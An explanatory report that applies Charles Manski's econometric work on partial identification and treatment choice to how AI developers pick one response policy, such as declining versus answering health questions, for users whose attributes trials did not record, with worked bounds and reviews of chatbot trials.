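# Choosing one AI safety policy for diverse users when trials do not record who the users are

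## The decision, the missing information and a worked example

A company that runs an AI chatbot must decide in advance how the chatbot will respond to certain kinds of request, such as questions about drug doses or managing debt. A rule for how to respond is a *policy*. It applies to everyone who makes the request, but whether a particular answer helps them depends on their age, health, finances and other circumstances. The company can compare policies by running a *trial*, in which it randomly assigns users to different policies and measures what happens to them. Often the results are available only as averages across all users, so the company knows little about how each policy affects particular groups, such as users with kidney disease.

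Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has studied the same problem for doctors, social workers and others who make decisions for many people. *Treatment Choice in Heterogeneous Populations Using Experiments without Covariate Data* (Manski, 1998) describes a physician who knows a great deal about each patient, including medical history and test results, and has read the trials of the available treatments. But the journal articles usually report results only for all patients or for broad risk groups, so the physician cannot tell from them which treatment is best for patients like the one being treated. Most of Manski's analysis also applies to chatbots. This report replaces his "treatment" with "policy" and the statistical term "covariate" with *attribute*, meaning any characteristic or circumstance of a user.

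### One answer for everyone who might ask

Frontier developers around the world have begun to publish documents that describe how they intend their models to behave (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*). One of these, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), sets out the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and it contains the plainest account of the choice this report examines. It gives the example of 1,000 different users asking which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas. A few may intend harm, but most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find anyway. Under the constitution, it is probably fine for Claude to say which chemicals people should keep apart and why, but Claude should be more hesitant if the message asks for detailed instructions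 for making the gas.

Claude's responses are "more like policies than individual choices", because so many people with different needs send it messages. Askell and colleagues suggest that the model look for the best response to everyone who might plausibly have sent a given message. That depends on the possible harms and benefits as well as on how many of those people mean ill. They want Claude to decline some tasks that are so dangerous that even one user in a million could use the help to hurt others. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking mean ill, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

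They treat a request for information about medication similarly. If the business that deploys Claude says the system assists intensive-care teams, Claude should be more willing to answer. If the business warns that users may be emotionally vulnerable, Claude should probably decline. For a general assistant, where nothing indicates who is asking, they lean towards giving the information and perhaps adding a safety message in case the user is vulnerable. They do not regard refusal as automatically safe, because people who needed the information go without it.

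OpenAI puts more weight on what the individual user intends, but it faces the same choice whenever a request arrives without context. The April edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for code and says nothing else. Some users want a long explanation and others just want code that runs, so OpenAI sets a default. It prefers to make such defaults "guidelines", which a hint in the conversation or the user's history is enough to override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that guidelines still work this way in the October 2026 edition.

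The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits OpenAI to never letting personalization override any principle above the guideline level in its own consumer products. OpenAI also makes some policies depend on a user's age. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduces separate principles for users aged 13 to 17.

These documents show that developers choose responses for whole populations of users, but they do not include the outcome data a developer would need to know how those users fare.

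### The example and the notation

A hypothetical developer has a chatbot that receives many requests for detailed health advice. The *user base* is everyone who sends such requests. The developer is considering two policies. Under policy A the chatbot declines to give detailed advice and refers the user elsewhere, for instance to a doctor. Under policy B it answers in detail and adds warnings.

For each user, y(t) is the outcome if the chatbot follows policy t, where t is either A or B. The outcome is 1 if things turn out well and 0 if they do not. Suppose for now that everyone agrees on what "well" means and that the developer can measure it. Every user has both a y(A) and a y(B), but nobody sees more than one of them, because each user gets only one of the two responses.

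The *population mean*, written E[y(t)], is the average of y(t) if everyone in the user base were under policy t. When outcomes are 0 or 1, it is the share of users with good outcomes. The developer runs a trial on a random sample of users, large enough that chance errors do not matter, and finds good outcomes for 70% of users under A and 82% under B. So E[y(A)] = 0.70 and E[y(B)] = 0.82.

Now bring in one attribute, x. Some users are vulnerable: their health or circumstances give the developer reason to worry about what a detailed answer might do. The developer knows from a source outside the trial that they make up 10% of the user base. The trial did not record who they were. The quantity the developer would like to have is the mean outcome within each group, E[y(t) | x], which reads as the average outcome under policy t among users with attribute x. The group means add up to the population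 mean in proportion to the size of the groups:

E[y(t)] = 0.1 × E[y(t) | vulnerable] + 0.9 × E[y(t) | other users]

Manski (2005), in *Social Choice with Partial Knowledge of Treatment Response*, assumes a utilitarian planner, here the developer, who wants the highest mean welfare in the population. Welfare can include more than the outcome itself. It may subtract the cost of a treatment, and it may count a death for far more than a wasted afternoon. The example does neither, so every bad outcome counts equally. That is a real simplification for health advice, and anyone representing the one-in-a-million cases in Anthropic's document would have to drop it.

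Given this aim, the best rule is to choose, for each group, the policy with the highest mean outcome in that group. The population mean is a weighted sum of the group means, and the choice for one group doesn't affect the other group's mean, so the developer can maximize each one separately. The argument holds only if each person's outcome depends only on the policy that person is under. It would fail if, for example, users passed the chatbot's detailed advice on to relatives who were under policy A.

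The same reasoning gives the value of knowing x, which is the difference between the mean the developer could reach by choosing the best policy for each group and the mean it could reach by choosing one policy for everybody. This value is never negative, provided that the developer knows the group means. It is zero for this decision if one policy is best for both groups, however much the groups differ otherwise.

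### What the developer knows, and when

The developer may or may not record users' attributes in the trial, and may or may not see them at deployment, when real users send requests. That gives four situations.

| | Attributes visible at deployment | Attributes not visible at deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Attributes recorded in the trial** | The developer knows which policy is best for each group and can apply it. | The developer knows how each group fares but cannot tell the groups apart, so it cannot target a policy at either. |
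| **Attributes not recorded in the trial** | The developer can treat groups differently but does not know which policy is best for each. Manski's planner is here. | The developer knows only the population mean under each policy and cannot tell users apart. AI developers are often here. |

In practice "recorded" has to mean that somebody also reports the outcomes separately for each group. Manski cites a trial of psychosocial treatments for cocaine dependence that placed 487 patients in four treatment groups. The researchers described the patients' race, sex, age, education, employment, drug use and psychiatric state in detail, and then reported no outcomes by any of these. A doctor reading the article was no better off than if they had never collected the data. (They did test whether the effects varied with psychiatric state or personality, but a test result of that kind does not give a doctor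 the group means.)

Manski offers two reasons why researchers leave attributes out. First, they often seem to assume, usually without saying so, that a treatment that is better on average is better for everyone, or at least worse for no group. If that were true, the average would be all anyone needed. Second, they tend to recruit just enough subjects to estimate the average precisely. Estimates for small groups are then imprecise, and results that miss the usual standards of precision commonly go unreported. The second reason would apply to the hypothetical trial because only about one participant in ten would be vulnerable.

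A chatbot developer's ability to see users' attributes at deployment is less clear-cut than a physician's ability to see a patient's. Askell and colleagues note that Claude typically cannot verify what people say about themselves, though an unverified claim can still make one reading of a request more likely than another. A developer may also see an attribute but not be allowed to use it. Manski lets x stand only for the attributes that the planner may use, so a forbidden attribute is equivalent to an invisible one in the decision.

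What a chatbot can observe about its users is also changing. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the current edition of OpenAI's document has a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. A chatbot that remembers a user's earlier questions about dialysis has in effect observed an attribute of that user. If the trial behind its health policy did not record kidney disease, the developer has moved from the bottom right of the table to the bottom left, and now has Manski's problem.

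That problem is *ambiguity*, meaning that the developer does not know enough about the group means to tell which policy is best. Adding participants would not solve it. A trial of ten million users that did not record their attributes would estimate the population means almost exactly, but it would still only narrow the mean among vulnerable users to a range. Econometricians call this *partial identification*, and the *identified range* contains every value consistent with the data and the developer's assumptions.

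Knowing more about users can even make the outcome worse here. Suppose the developer starts to recognize vulnerable users and, out of caution, gives them policy A while everyone else gets B. This may protect them, but many of them might be unable to get a doctor's appointment, so that the referral leads nowhere and they would have done better with a detailed answer and a warning. In that case, the cautious policy pushes the population mean below the 82% that the developer would have had by treating everyone alike. Manski proves more generally that when a planner knows nothing about how groups respond, each extra attribute enlarges the set of possible rules, and the worst rule in the larger set is at least as bad as the worst in the smaller one.

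### When the average is enough

A developer in the bottom right of the table may still be able to choose the best policy. Suppose that the developer cannot tell users apart, that the trial's participants are representative of the user base, and that only the population mean matters. A *uniform policy* gives everyone the same response. The two uniform policies have means of 70% and 82%, so the developer should choose B, the one with the higher mean. The developer doesn't need to know the group means, because no available policy uses them.

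The developer could also adopt a *split policy*, which randomly assigns a fraction d of indistinguishable users to B and the rest to A. The population mean is then 0.70 + 0.12d, which is highest when d is 1 and everyone gets B. A policy is *dominated* if another does at least as well in every case consistent with what the developer knows, and better in at least one. A and every split are dominated because B does better in every such case.

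So missing attributes don't make the decision worse by themselves. They can do so only if one of the three conditions fails, and for AI developers each condition is open to doubt.

The developer may be able to treat users differently through age settings, memory or instructions from the business that deploys the model. It could then also choose a policy such as A for vulnerable users and B for the rest, but the trial does not reveal the mean outcome of such a policy.

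The trial's participants may also differ from the user base. Manski assumes that they do not, and concedes that this is often optimistic. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) complains that researchers who run experiments commonly fail to take this problem seriously. He says they care whether the findings hold for the people they studied, and discuss whether they hold for anyone else only in a few closing remarks. If the hypothetical trial's participants were healthier than the average user, the 82% applies to them, and the figure for the user base could be lower, perhaps low enough to reverse the ranking.

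Or the developer may care about more than the average. Askell and colleagues list the protection of vulnerable groups among the things Claude should weigh, separately from the benefits to society, and many people would object to a policy that improved the average by injuring the sick. Manski set such aims aside in earlier work because the planner can no longer choose for each group separately once welfare depends on how groups compare with one another. But Manski has since said that the general approach applies equally to planners who care about justice or fairness.

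Where ambiguity remains, the developer needs a criterion for choosing a policy without knowing which case is true. Manski repeatedly discusses two. *Maximin* picks the policy whose worst possible outcome is best. *Minimax regret* picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, where *regret* is the welfare a policy loses compared with the best available policy in the true case. The two can favor different policies, because a policy with a poor worst case may have little regret if every alternative would have done just as poorly in that case. Manski prefers minimax regret because a policy with small maximum regret is close to the best in every possible case. But in the 2005 book he says that decision theorists have reached no consensus on a criterion and perhaps never will.

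## Work out what a trial without user attributes reveals

Before picking a criterion, the developer can work out how much ambiguity the trial leaves, using only arithmetic. Manski (1993), in *The Mixing Problem in Program Evaluation*, asked what experiments that treat everyone alike can reveal about a program that treats people differently. The 1998 paper applies the answer to treatment choice.

### A range for each group

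Start with policy A. The trial found good outcomes for 70% of users, and the developer knows that 10% of users are vulnerable, so

0.70 = 0.1 × E[y(A) | vulnerable] + 0.9 × E[y(A) | other users]

This is one equation with two unknowns, so it has many solutions. But each unknown is a share of users and must lie between 0 and 1, which rules out most of them. If all 10 vulnerable users in every 100 did well under A, the other 90 users would account for 60 of the 70 good outcomes, a success rate of 66.7%. If no vulnerable user did well, the other 90 would account for all 70, a rate of 77.8%. Every rate in between is also possible.

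The same steps reveal nothing about the success rate among the vulnerable users. It could be anything from 0 to 100%, because the other 90 users could account for all 70 good outcomes or for only 60 of them.

In general, if a group makes up a share p of the user base and the population mean is M, the group's mean lies between

max{0, (M − (1 − p)) / p} and min{1, M / p}

The lower limit applies if good outcomes go first to people outside the group, and the group gets any that are left. The upper limit applies if good outcomes go first to the group's members. Here are the results for both policies.

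| Group | Share of users | Good outcomes under A | Good outcomes under B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable users | 10% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| Other users | 90% | 66.7 to 77.8% | 80.0 to 91.1% |

For the other users, the lowest possible rate under B is above the highest possible rate under A. The developer therefore knows that B is better for them, even though nobody recorded which participants they were. For the vulnerable users it knows nothing at all. These bounds are *sharp*, meaning that every value inside them is consistent with the trial. (Sampling error, which the example ignores, would widen them.)

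The formula works only if outcomes have a known minimum and maximum, which the developer can then rescale to 0 and 1. But if the developer counts a death as a thousand times worse than a wasted afternoon, the range of outcomes becomes very wide, and not knowing where a group falls within it becomes a much bigger problem.

### Which of the four rules survive

With two policies and two groups, the developer has four possible rules, not counting random splits. Two of them give everyone the same policy, and much research considers only those two. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a common version of the planner's problem in which every person must receive the same treatment.

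The other two rules treat the groups differently. Call A for vulnerable users and B for the rest the *cautious rule*, and call B for vulnerable users and A for the rest the *reverse rule*. Nobody in the trial was under either rule, but the group ranges put limits on both. Under the cautious rule the population mean is

0.1 × E[y(A) | vulnerable] + 0.9 × E[y(B) | other users]

The first term is between 0 and 10 percentage points, and the second is between 72 and 82. Nothing in the trial connects how vulnerable users fare under A with how other users fare under B, so both terms can be at their lowest or both at their highest. The mean therefore lies between 72% and 92%. The same calculation for the reverse rule gives 60% to 80%.

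| Rule | Population mean | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A for everyone | 70% | Dominated by B for everyone |
| B for everyone | 82% | Not dominated |
| Cautious rule: A for vulnerable, B for others | 72 to 92% | Not dominated |
| Reverse rule: B for vulnerable, A for others | 60 to 80% | Dominated by B for everyone |

Manski gives the bounds for groups of any size. Write M(A) and M(B) for the two population means in the trial, and P(a) and P(b) for the shares of two groups a and b. If group a gets policy A and group b gets policy B, the population mean is at least

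max{0, M(A) − P(b)} + max{0, M(B) − P(a)}

and at most

min{P(a), M(A)} + min{P(b), M(B)}

Manski points out that a mixture of A and B does better than A alone (70%) and worse than B alone (82%) if the same policy is better in both groups. Otherwise, the mixture can fall outside that range. For example, the cautious rule reaches 92% if A works for every vulnerable user and B for none of them.

Manski then goes through six cases, which differ in how the two success rates and the two group shares are ordered. In all six, the same comparison determines whether a rule that treats the groups differently is dominated. If B did better in the trial, giving B to everyone dominates a rule that gives B to only one group when that group's share of the user base is smaller than B's lead. Here that lead is 12 percentage points.

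The reverse rule can't beat B for everyone, because that would require the other users to do better under A than under B. Vulnerable users are 10% of the user base, so even if all of them did badly under A and well under B, they would account for only 10 points of B's 12-point lead in the trial. The rest of the lead must come from the other users, so B must be better for them.

This argument no longer holds once the vulnerable share reaches 12%. If the share were 15%, the trial results could have come from a population in which A fails every vulnerable user and B works for all of them, while the other users have good outcomes 82.4% of the time under A and 78.8% under B. A would then be the better policy for the majority, so the developer could no longer discard the reverse rule.

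That leaves only two percentage points between the share in the example and the share at which the conclusion fails, so the developer needs a good estimate of how many users are vulnerable and a careful definition of "vulnerable". If it counted everybody with a chronic illness, the share would probably be well over 12%, and the trial would no longer show which policy is better for either group.

Smaller groups require a much larger lead. To know that B is better for the vulnerable 10%, the developer would need B to lead by more than 90 percentage points, because the other 90% of users could account for any smaller lead. For any group that makes up less than half of the user base, the required lead is more than 50 points. Few trials of two sensible policies will produce such a lead, so a developer can almost never use an average result to choose a policy for a minority of its users.

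A trial can eliminate between zero and three of the four rules, depending on the numbers. It eliminates none if the two policies tie. It eliminates three if, say, A succeeds 20% of the time and B 90%, and the groups are equal in size, because B's 70-point lead then exceeds each group's 50% share of users. If B did better on average, B for everyone always survives, because both groups might respond exactly as the average user does, and in that case no other rule beats it. Manski warns that this does not prove it is the best rule, only that the evidence does not refute it.

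### Preschool and high school graduation

Manski illustrates the bounds with the Perry Preschool Project. Starting in 1962, this trial provided intensive educational and social services to low-income Black children in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and compared them with similar children who received no special services. By age 19, 67% of the preschool group had graduated from high school, against 49% of the others. A social worker might want as many such children as possible to graduate. The social worker can see whether a child comes from an intact two-parent family, but has only these two overall graduation rates from the trial.

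If half of the children come from intact families, giving preschool to only one of the two groups could produce a graduation rate anywhere from 17% to 99%, whichever group gets it. Suppose children from intact families graduate 98% of the time without preschool and 34% of the time with it, while the other children never graduate without preschool and always do with it. Giving preschool only to the second group would then yield 99%, and giving it only to the first would yield 17%. These rates are hard to believe, but they match both of the trial's averages, so the social worker needs knowledge from outside the trial to reject them.

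The choice is much easier if only 10% of the children come from intact families. Those children can account for at most 10 points of preschool's 18-point lead, so preschool must help the other 90% on average, and they should all get it. Giving preschool only to the 10% would produce a graduation rate of 39% to 59%, below the 67% from giving it to everyone. Withholding it only from the 10% would produce 57% to 77%. The social worker is therefore unsure only about the 10%, just as the chatbot developer is unsure only about its vulnerable users.

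Manski's attribute, family status, was hypothetical, but the Perry researchers recorded several real ones, including sex. In *Analyzing Social Experiments as Implemented*, Heckman, Moon and colleagues (2010) reanalyzed the data and found that preschool's effect on graduation by age 19 differed greatly by sex, which the averages had almost entirely hidden. Among girls, the graduation rate was 23% without preschool and 61 points higher with it. Among boys, it was 51% without preschool and 3 points lower with it. (These rates average to less than the ones Manski used, presumably because the two sources count graduates differently.)

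These results don't show that preschool harmed the boys' chances of graduating. The study had only 123 children, 72 of them boys, and the planners had moved some children between groups after the initial assignment. After Heckman and colleagues adjusted for family background and IQ, the effect on boys was between zero and plus 2 points. The difference between boys and girls is much better supported, with a p-value of 0.003.

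A planner who responded by reserving preschool for girls would still have made an expensive mistake. Schweinhart, in *The High/Scope Perry Preschool Study Through Age 40*, attributes 93% of the program's financial return to the public to the male participants, mostly because they went on to commit fewer crimes. Subgroup results can guide decisions only about the outcome they measure. A chatbot developer that recorded which users had kidney disease but measured only their satisfaction with the answer could be misled in the same way.

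### Results for one attribute at a time

Medical journals often report results for subgroups, but usually by one attribute at a time, such as for men and women, and then separately for older and younger patients. But doctors treat patients who have a combination of attributes, such as older women. In *Partial Identification of Personalized Treatment Response with Trial-reported Analyses of Binary Subgroups*, Li, Litvin and Manski (2022) studied how much such reports reveal about a particular combination.

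Li and colleagues examined a large trial of the diabetes drug empagliflozin, in which 4,687 patients received the drug and 2,333 a placebo. The main outcome was a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular causes. Among patients on the drug, the published rates for men, women, patients under or over 65, and patients with lower or higher long-term blood sugar were all between 9.1% and 11.4%. These rates barely narrow down the rate for a combination of attributes, such as older women with high blood sugar. Li and colleagues computed the range of possible rates for all eight combinations, with the drug and with the placebo, and none was narrower than 2% to 100%.

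The ranges are this wide because the article did not report how many patients had each combination. Any one combination could be so rare that its patients' outcomes hardly affect the published averages, so those outcomes could be almost anything. Li and colleagues show that the mean for the combination can be well below some level even if every relevant average is above it. Further assumptions about how much groups differ can narrow such ranges considerably, but they would have to come from outside the published figures.

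A chatbot developer could make the same mistake by publishing one set of results by age and another by health condition. Even if detailed answers did well among older users and among users with kidney disease, they might not do well among older users with kidney disease.

### When seeing an attribute helps and when it hurts

The developer can use the bounds to work out how much it could gain or lose by recognizing vulnerable users at deployment. The table gives two cases that match the trial exactly, one in which detailed answers harm vulnerable users and one in which referrals fail them.

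| | Detailed answers harm the vulnerable | Referrals fail the vulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable users under A | 70% | 25% |
| Vulnerable users under B | 10% | 55% |
| Other users under A | 70% | 75% |
| Other users under B | 90% | 85% |
| Population mean, B for everyone | 82% | 82% |
| Population mean, cautious rule | 88% | 79% |

A developer that knew detailed answers were harmful to vulnerable users would adopt the cautious rule and gain 6 points. If it knew that referrals were failing them, it would keep B for everyone and lose nothing by being able to tell the groups apart. Manski proves that this holds in general. In the simplest version, where the alternative is to see no attributes at all,

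E{ max over t of E[y(t) | x] } ≥ max over t of E[y(t)]

The left side is the population mean when each group gets the policy that is best for it. The right side is the mean when everyone gets the policy that is best on average. The result follows from *Jensen's inequality*, which implies here that the average of the groups' maximums is at least the maximum of their averages. Intuitively, a developer that knows the group means can always ignore users' attributes, so knowing them cannot make the outcome worse.

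But the developer in the example does not know the group means. If it adopts the cautious rule and the second case is true, it ends up with 79%, 3 points less than if it had never been able to recognize vulnerable users. Jensen's inequality also gives Manski's result, mentioned earlier, about the worst rule open to a planner who knows nothing about how groups respond:

E{ min over t of E[y(t) | x] } ≤ min over t of E[y(t)]

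When detailed answers harm the vulnerable, a planner who can't see attributes does worst by giving everyone A, which yields a mean of 70%. A planner who can see who is vulnerable could lower the mean to 64% by giving each group the policy that is worse for it.

The developer is better off than that planner, because its trial has already ruled out the reverse rule and using A for everyone. The cautious rule could still be a mistake, but it moves only 10% of users from B to A. It can therefore change the mean by at most 10 points from 82%, which gives the range of 72% to 92%. The trial doesn't show how likely a gain or a loss is, so the symmetry of this range doesn't mean that they are equally likely.

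Manski concludes that, except in special circumstances, a planner in this position cannot tell whether using attributes will improve decisions or make them worse. In *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*, Manski (1999) adds that the planner must still choose, and may have good reasons for the choice, but cannot claim on the evidence alone that it is optimal.

### When leaving attributes out does no harm

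Besides Manski's two reasons for leaving attributes out, AI developers may do so simply because they do not have the information. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the ChatGPT platform did not then collect much of what researchers would want to know about its users, such as their gender or familiarity with AI. The study supplemented its analysis of platform data with a separate randomized trial, run with the MIT Media Lab.

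A researcher may also benefit from leaving attributes out. *Identification Design* (2025) models a researcher who wants a particular treatment adopted and decides which variables to disclose to a decision maker who judges treatments by their worst case. In one example, the decision maker chooses the researcher's preferred treatment when shown only treatments and outcomes, but not when shown everything. The result is theoretical and doesn't show that anyone behaves this way. Selective disclosure would matter most where a developer reports its trials to a regulator or to the businesses that deploy its model, since they would see only what the developer chose to disclose.

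Omitting user attributes does no harm if the effect has the same sign in every group. More exactly, the assumption is that either E[y(B) | x] ≥ E[y(A) | x] for every value of x, or E[y(B) | x] ≤ E[y(A) | x] for every value of x. The population means then show which is true. Since B did better on average, it must be at least as good as A in both groups, so using B for everyone is the best rule. The cautious rule could then yield at most 82%, not 92%.

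This assumption is much weaker than assuming that the policy has the same effect on everybody, which Manski says is usually hard to believe. The same-sign assumption would still hold if B helped most users a great deal and the vulnerable hardly at all. It fails only if the better policy for one group is the worse one for another, which statisticians call a *qualitative interaction*.

For many attributes, it may be reasonable to assume that the effect has the same sign in both groups. It is hard to think of a reason why users with an even birthday would be better off with a referral when everyone else is better off with a detailed answer. But the developer in the example singled out vulnerable users because it worried that detailed answers might harm them, so making this assumption would assume away the problem it set out to study. Manski argues more generally that an assumption nobody finds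 credible does not eliminate ambiguity, even if it produces a definite answer.

There is also evidence that AI advice can help some people and harm others. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a field experiment in Kenya that gave randomly chosen small-business owners access to an assistant built on GPT-4, an early model by current standards. The experiment had more than 600 participants, according to Columbia Business School. The researchers detected no average effect on revenues and profits. When they split the owners by how well their businesses had done beforehand, they found that access to the assistant made low performers do nearly 10% worse and may have made high performers do more than 15% better.

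The experiment compared having an assistant with not having one, so it is not direct evidence about two ways of answering a health question. The estimate for the high performers is also uncertain. Still, without records of earlier performance, the researchers would have seen only an average effect close to zero, with no sign that the assistant was making some users do worse.

The difference came from which advice the owners chose to follow, and apparently not from what they asked or the advice they received. Someone who read only the conversations would probably not have noticed that one group was getting worse results.

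## Check who took part, who judged the answers and what the judges could see

The ranges in the previous section are based on 70% good outcomes under A and 82% under B, but these figures may not hold for the whole user base. The trial's participants may differ from the users, or whoever scored the outcomes may have known too little about the participants to recognize a bad one. Many developers also compare answers by asking people which they prefer, without measuring outcomes, so they may not learn even the average outcome.

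### When vulnerable users are missing from the trial

Suppose the developer kept vulnerable users out of its trial. This would be a natural precaution, and doctors may have to exclude vulnerable patients from theirs. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of medical research ethics, doctors should enroll their own patients only if they have good reason to believe that taking part will not harm the patients' health.

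The 70% and 82% would then describe only the other users. Kline and Tamer (2018), in *Identification of Treatment Effects with Selective Participation in a Randomized Trial*, work out what a trial like this reveals about everyone. They fill in the missing people's outcomes with the worst and the best possible values. If B leads by L among the participants, and a share s of users is missing, the effect of moving everyone from A to B lies between

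(1 − s) × L − s and (1 − s) × L + s

In the example, B's 12-point lead among 90% of users contributes 10.8 points to the effect over all users. The missing 10% could subtract up to 10 points, if A works for all of them and B for none, or add up to 10 in the opposite case. The overall effect is therefore between +0.8 and +20.8 points, so B is still the better uniform policy, though possibly by only 0.8 points.

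If vulnerable users are 15% of the user base, the same calculation gives −4.8 to +25.2 points, and the developer no longer knows which policy is better on average. The sign becomes uncertain when s exceeds L / (1 + L), which for a 12-point lead is 10.7%. (The next section is about choosing a policy in that situation.)

One advantage of leaving vulnerable users out is that the developer now knows the other users' success rates exactly, not just as ranges. It knows no less about vulnerable users than before, but it can no longer compare the policies across the whole user base. The earlier trial's totals included vulnerable participants' outcomes, even though nobody could identify those participants, so B's 12-point lead held for the user base as a whole, however many users were vulnerable.

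People who decline to take part cause the same problem. Kline and Tamer divide a trial into three steps: researchers invite people, some agree, and the researchers randomly assign those who agreed to treatments. The researchers control the first and last steps but not the second. If the people invited are a fair sample of users, the formula applies with s as the share who declined. With a 12-point lead, more than 89.3% of those invited would have to agree for the sign to be certain. If the people invited are not a fair sample, the developer would have to count every user outside the trial as missing. For a chatbot with millions of users, the range would then be close to −100 to +100 points.

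There is also reason to expect people who decline to differ from those who join. In Kline and Tamer's simple model, anyone can already get the old treatment outside the trial, so people should join only if the new treatment would work at least as well for them. If people have some idea how they would respond, those who join will tend to be those whom the new treatment suits. Kline and Tamer concede that people do not know this in advance, but think the model is a good first approximation. With chatbots, people who have found detailed answers useful are probably more willing to join a study of such answers.

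Researchers often report that their treatment groups are similar in age, income and other characteristics. This is evidence that the random assignment worked, but not that participants resemble the people who did not take part. The developer should compare participants with those who declined, and with the user base. It could also vary the payment for taking part. If people who join only for a higher payment respond differently to the policies, participation is selective. Neither check is conclusive, since people can differ in ways that nobody recorded.

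If participation was selective, the developer can't assume that B's 12-point lead holds for the whole user base, because the worry is that vulnerable users respond differently to detailed answers. The lead would hold if people outside the trial did better or worse than participants by the same amount under both policies, although the 70% and 82% would still be wrong for the user base.

### Whom chatbot trials recruit

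For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They balanced the groups to resemble the national population. Each participant read a medical case and decided how urgently the patient needed care and which conditions might be responsible. Some participants used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The chatbot users were no better at judging urgency and were worse at naming conditions, with the control group having 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant one. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all far behind current models.

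Bean and colleagues recorded participants' education, fluency in English, internet habits, medical expertise and experience with chatbots. They tested whether these affected the results, and published a breakdown by sex. This is much more than doctors would get from the cocaine trial that Manski criticized. But all the participants were playing a role assigned to them. In one case, they had to imagine being a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. Their own illnesses had no bearing on whether their answers were right. Even if the researchers had recorded who had kidney disease, they could not have learned how those people fare when they ask a chatbot about themselves.

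They chose written cases to limit the risk to participants, and they point out that this leaves out the urgency and stress of a real emergency. It was a sensible choice for a first trial, but it means that no participants were medically vulnerable in the sense that matters here, although some may well have been ill.

A trial by Google DeepMind collected far more information about its participants. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot had no information about the participant, one had summaries of their earlier conversations, and one had a summary of their answers to a survey. The survey took a typical participant 26 minutes and covered demographics, psychological traits, life events, lifestyle and personal circumstances.

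The main analyses compare the three versions and the five sessions, not different kinds of people. They show, for example, that participants were at first less inclined to follow the advice of the two personalized versions. Although the researchers had collected a great deal of personal information, these analyses don't show whether lonely participants reacted differently from participants with many friends. A developer with data like these could estimate the mean for each group without another trial, if the groups were large enough.

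Akbulut and colleagues also report that their results include 992 of the 1,381 people who completed the survey, or 72%. If the hypothetical health trial had kept the same share, Kline and Tamer's formula implies that a 12-point lead among those who remained would be consistent with an effect anywhere between about −20 and +37 points. They excluded some people for skipping too many questions or giving answers that hardly varied. This rule was meant to remove careless participants, but it could also remove people who dislike giving personal information, which matters because the study was partly about how much people disclose.

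Researchers usually deal with such losses by making an assumption. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial of personal advice with 1,400 US adults. The researchers assumed that data were *missing at random*, meaning that people with missing answers resemble those who answered, after adjusting for the information recorded about both groups. This may be reasonable, but the result then depends partly on the assumption, which is harder to believe when the researchers recorded less.

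The same trial's participants matched the US census on age, gender and ethnicity, but they could still have included too few people with serious debts or chronic illnesses. The census is also the wrong standard for the hypothetical developer, whose users are probably less healthy than adults in general.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) comes closer to the right population. It reports a US trial in which patients with an upcoming medical appointment prepared for it by asking either a specialized AI agent or an ordinary chatbot about their own health. Participants had to use the Google Health app and consent to the study, so the trial still leaves out patients who avoid such apps.

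### Judges who know nothing about the user

Even a perfect sample is of little use if the trial measures the wrong outcomes. Measuring what happens to people who take advice is slow and expensive, so developers often have a person or another AI model judge how safe the answers are. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that did this with a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Of the participants who talked to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, 75% later said they had followed its advice. An automated grader read the transcripts and found that the advice rarely violated best practice for safety, but a grader that has only the transcript cannot take account of anything the user left out.

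In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters to have information about the user. They used AI models to turn about 2,700 Reddit posts on health and personal finance into general questions that anyone might ask. They kept 48 questions, six for each of eight themes, such as managing debt. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models at the time, answered them without knowing anything about the person asking.

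Kempermann and colleagues then recruited people with postgraduate degrees and professional experience in healthcare or financial advice, and asked them to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A client could be vulnerable because of low income, debt, isolation, chronic illness or difficulty with technology. Highly vulnerable clients had several of these problems. The researchers kept three profiles for each combination of vulnerability level and theme, 72 in all.

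The judge was o3, another OpenAI model. It considered how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer had adequate safeguards, then scored the answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). In *context-blind scoring* it judged the answer for a generic user. In *context-aware scoring* it followed the same procedure but also had the client's profile.

| Client's vulnerability | Context-blind score | Context-aware score |
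| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, finance questions | 5 | About 5 |
| Medium, health questions | 5 | 4 |
| High | 5 | 3 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The two-point drop for highly vulnerable clients appeared with all three models and in both domains. The answers were identical, so the drop came entirely from the information the judge had.

A developer who looks only at average scores could easily miss this drop. If 10% of users are highly vulnerable and the answers they get score 3, while everyone else's score 5, the average is still 4.8. Context-aware scoring therefore helps only if the developer reports each group's scores separately.

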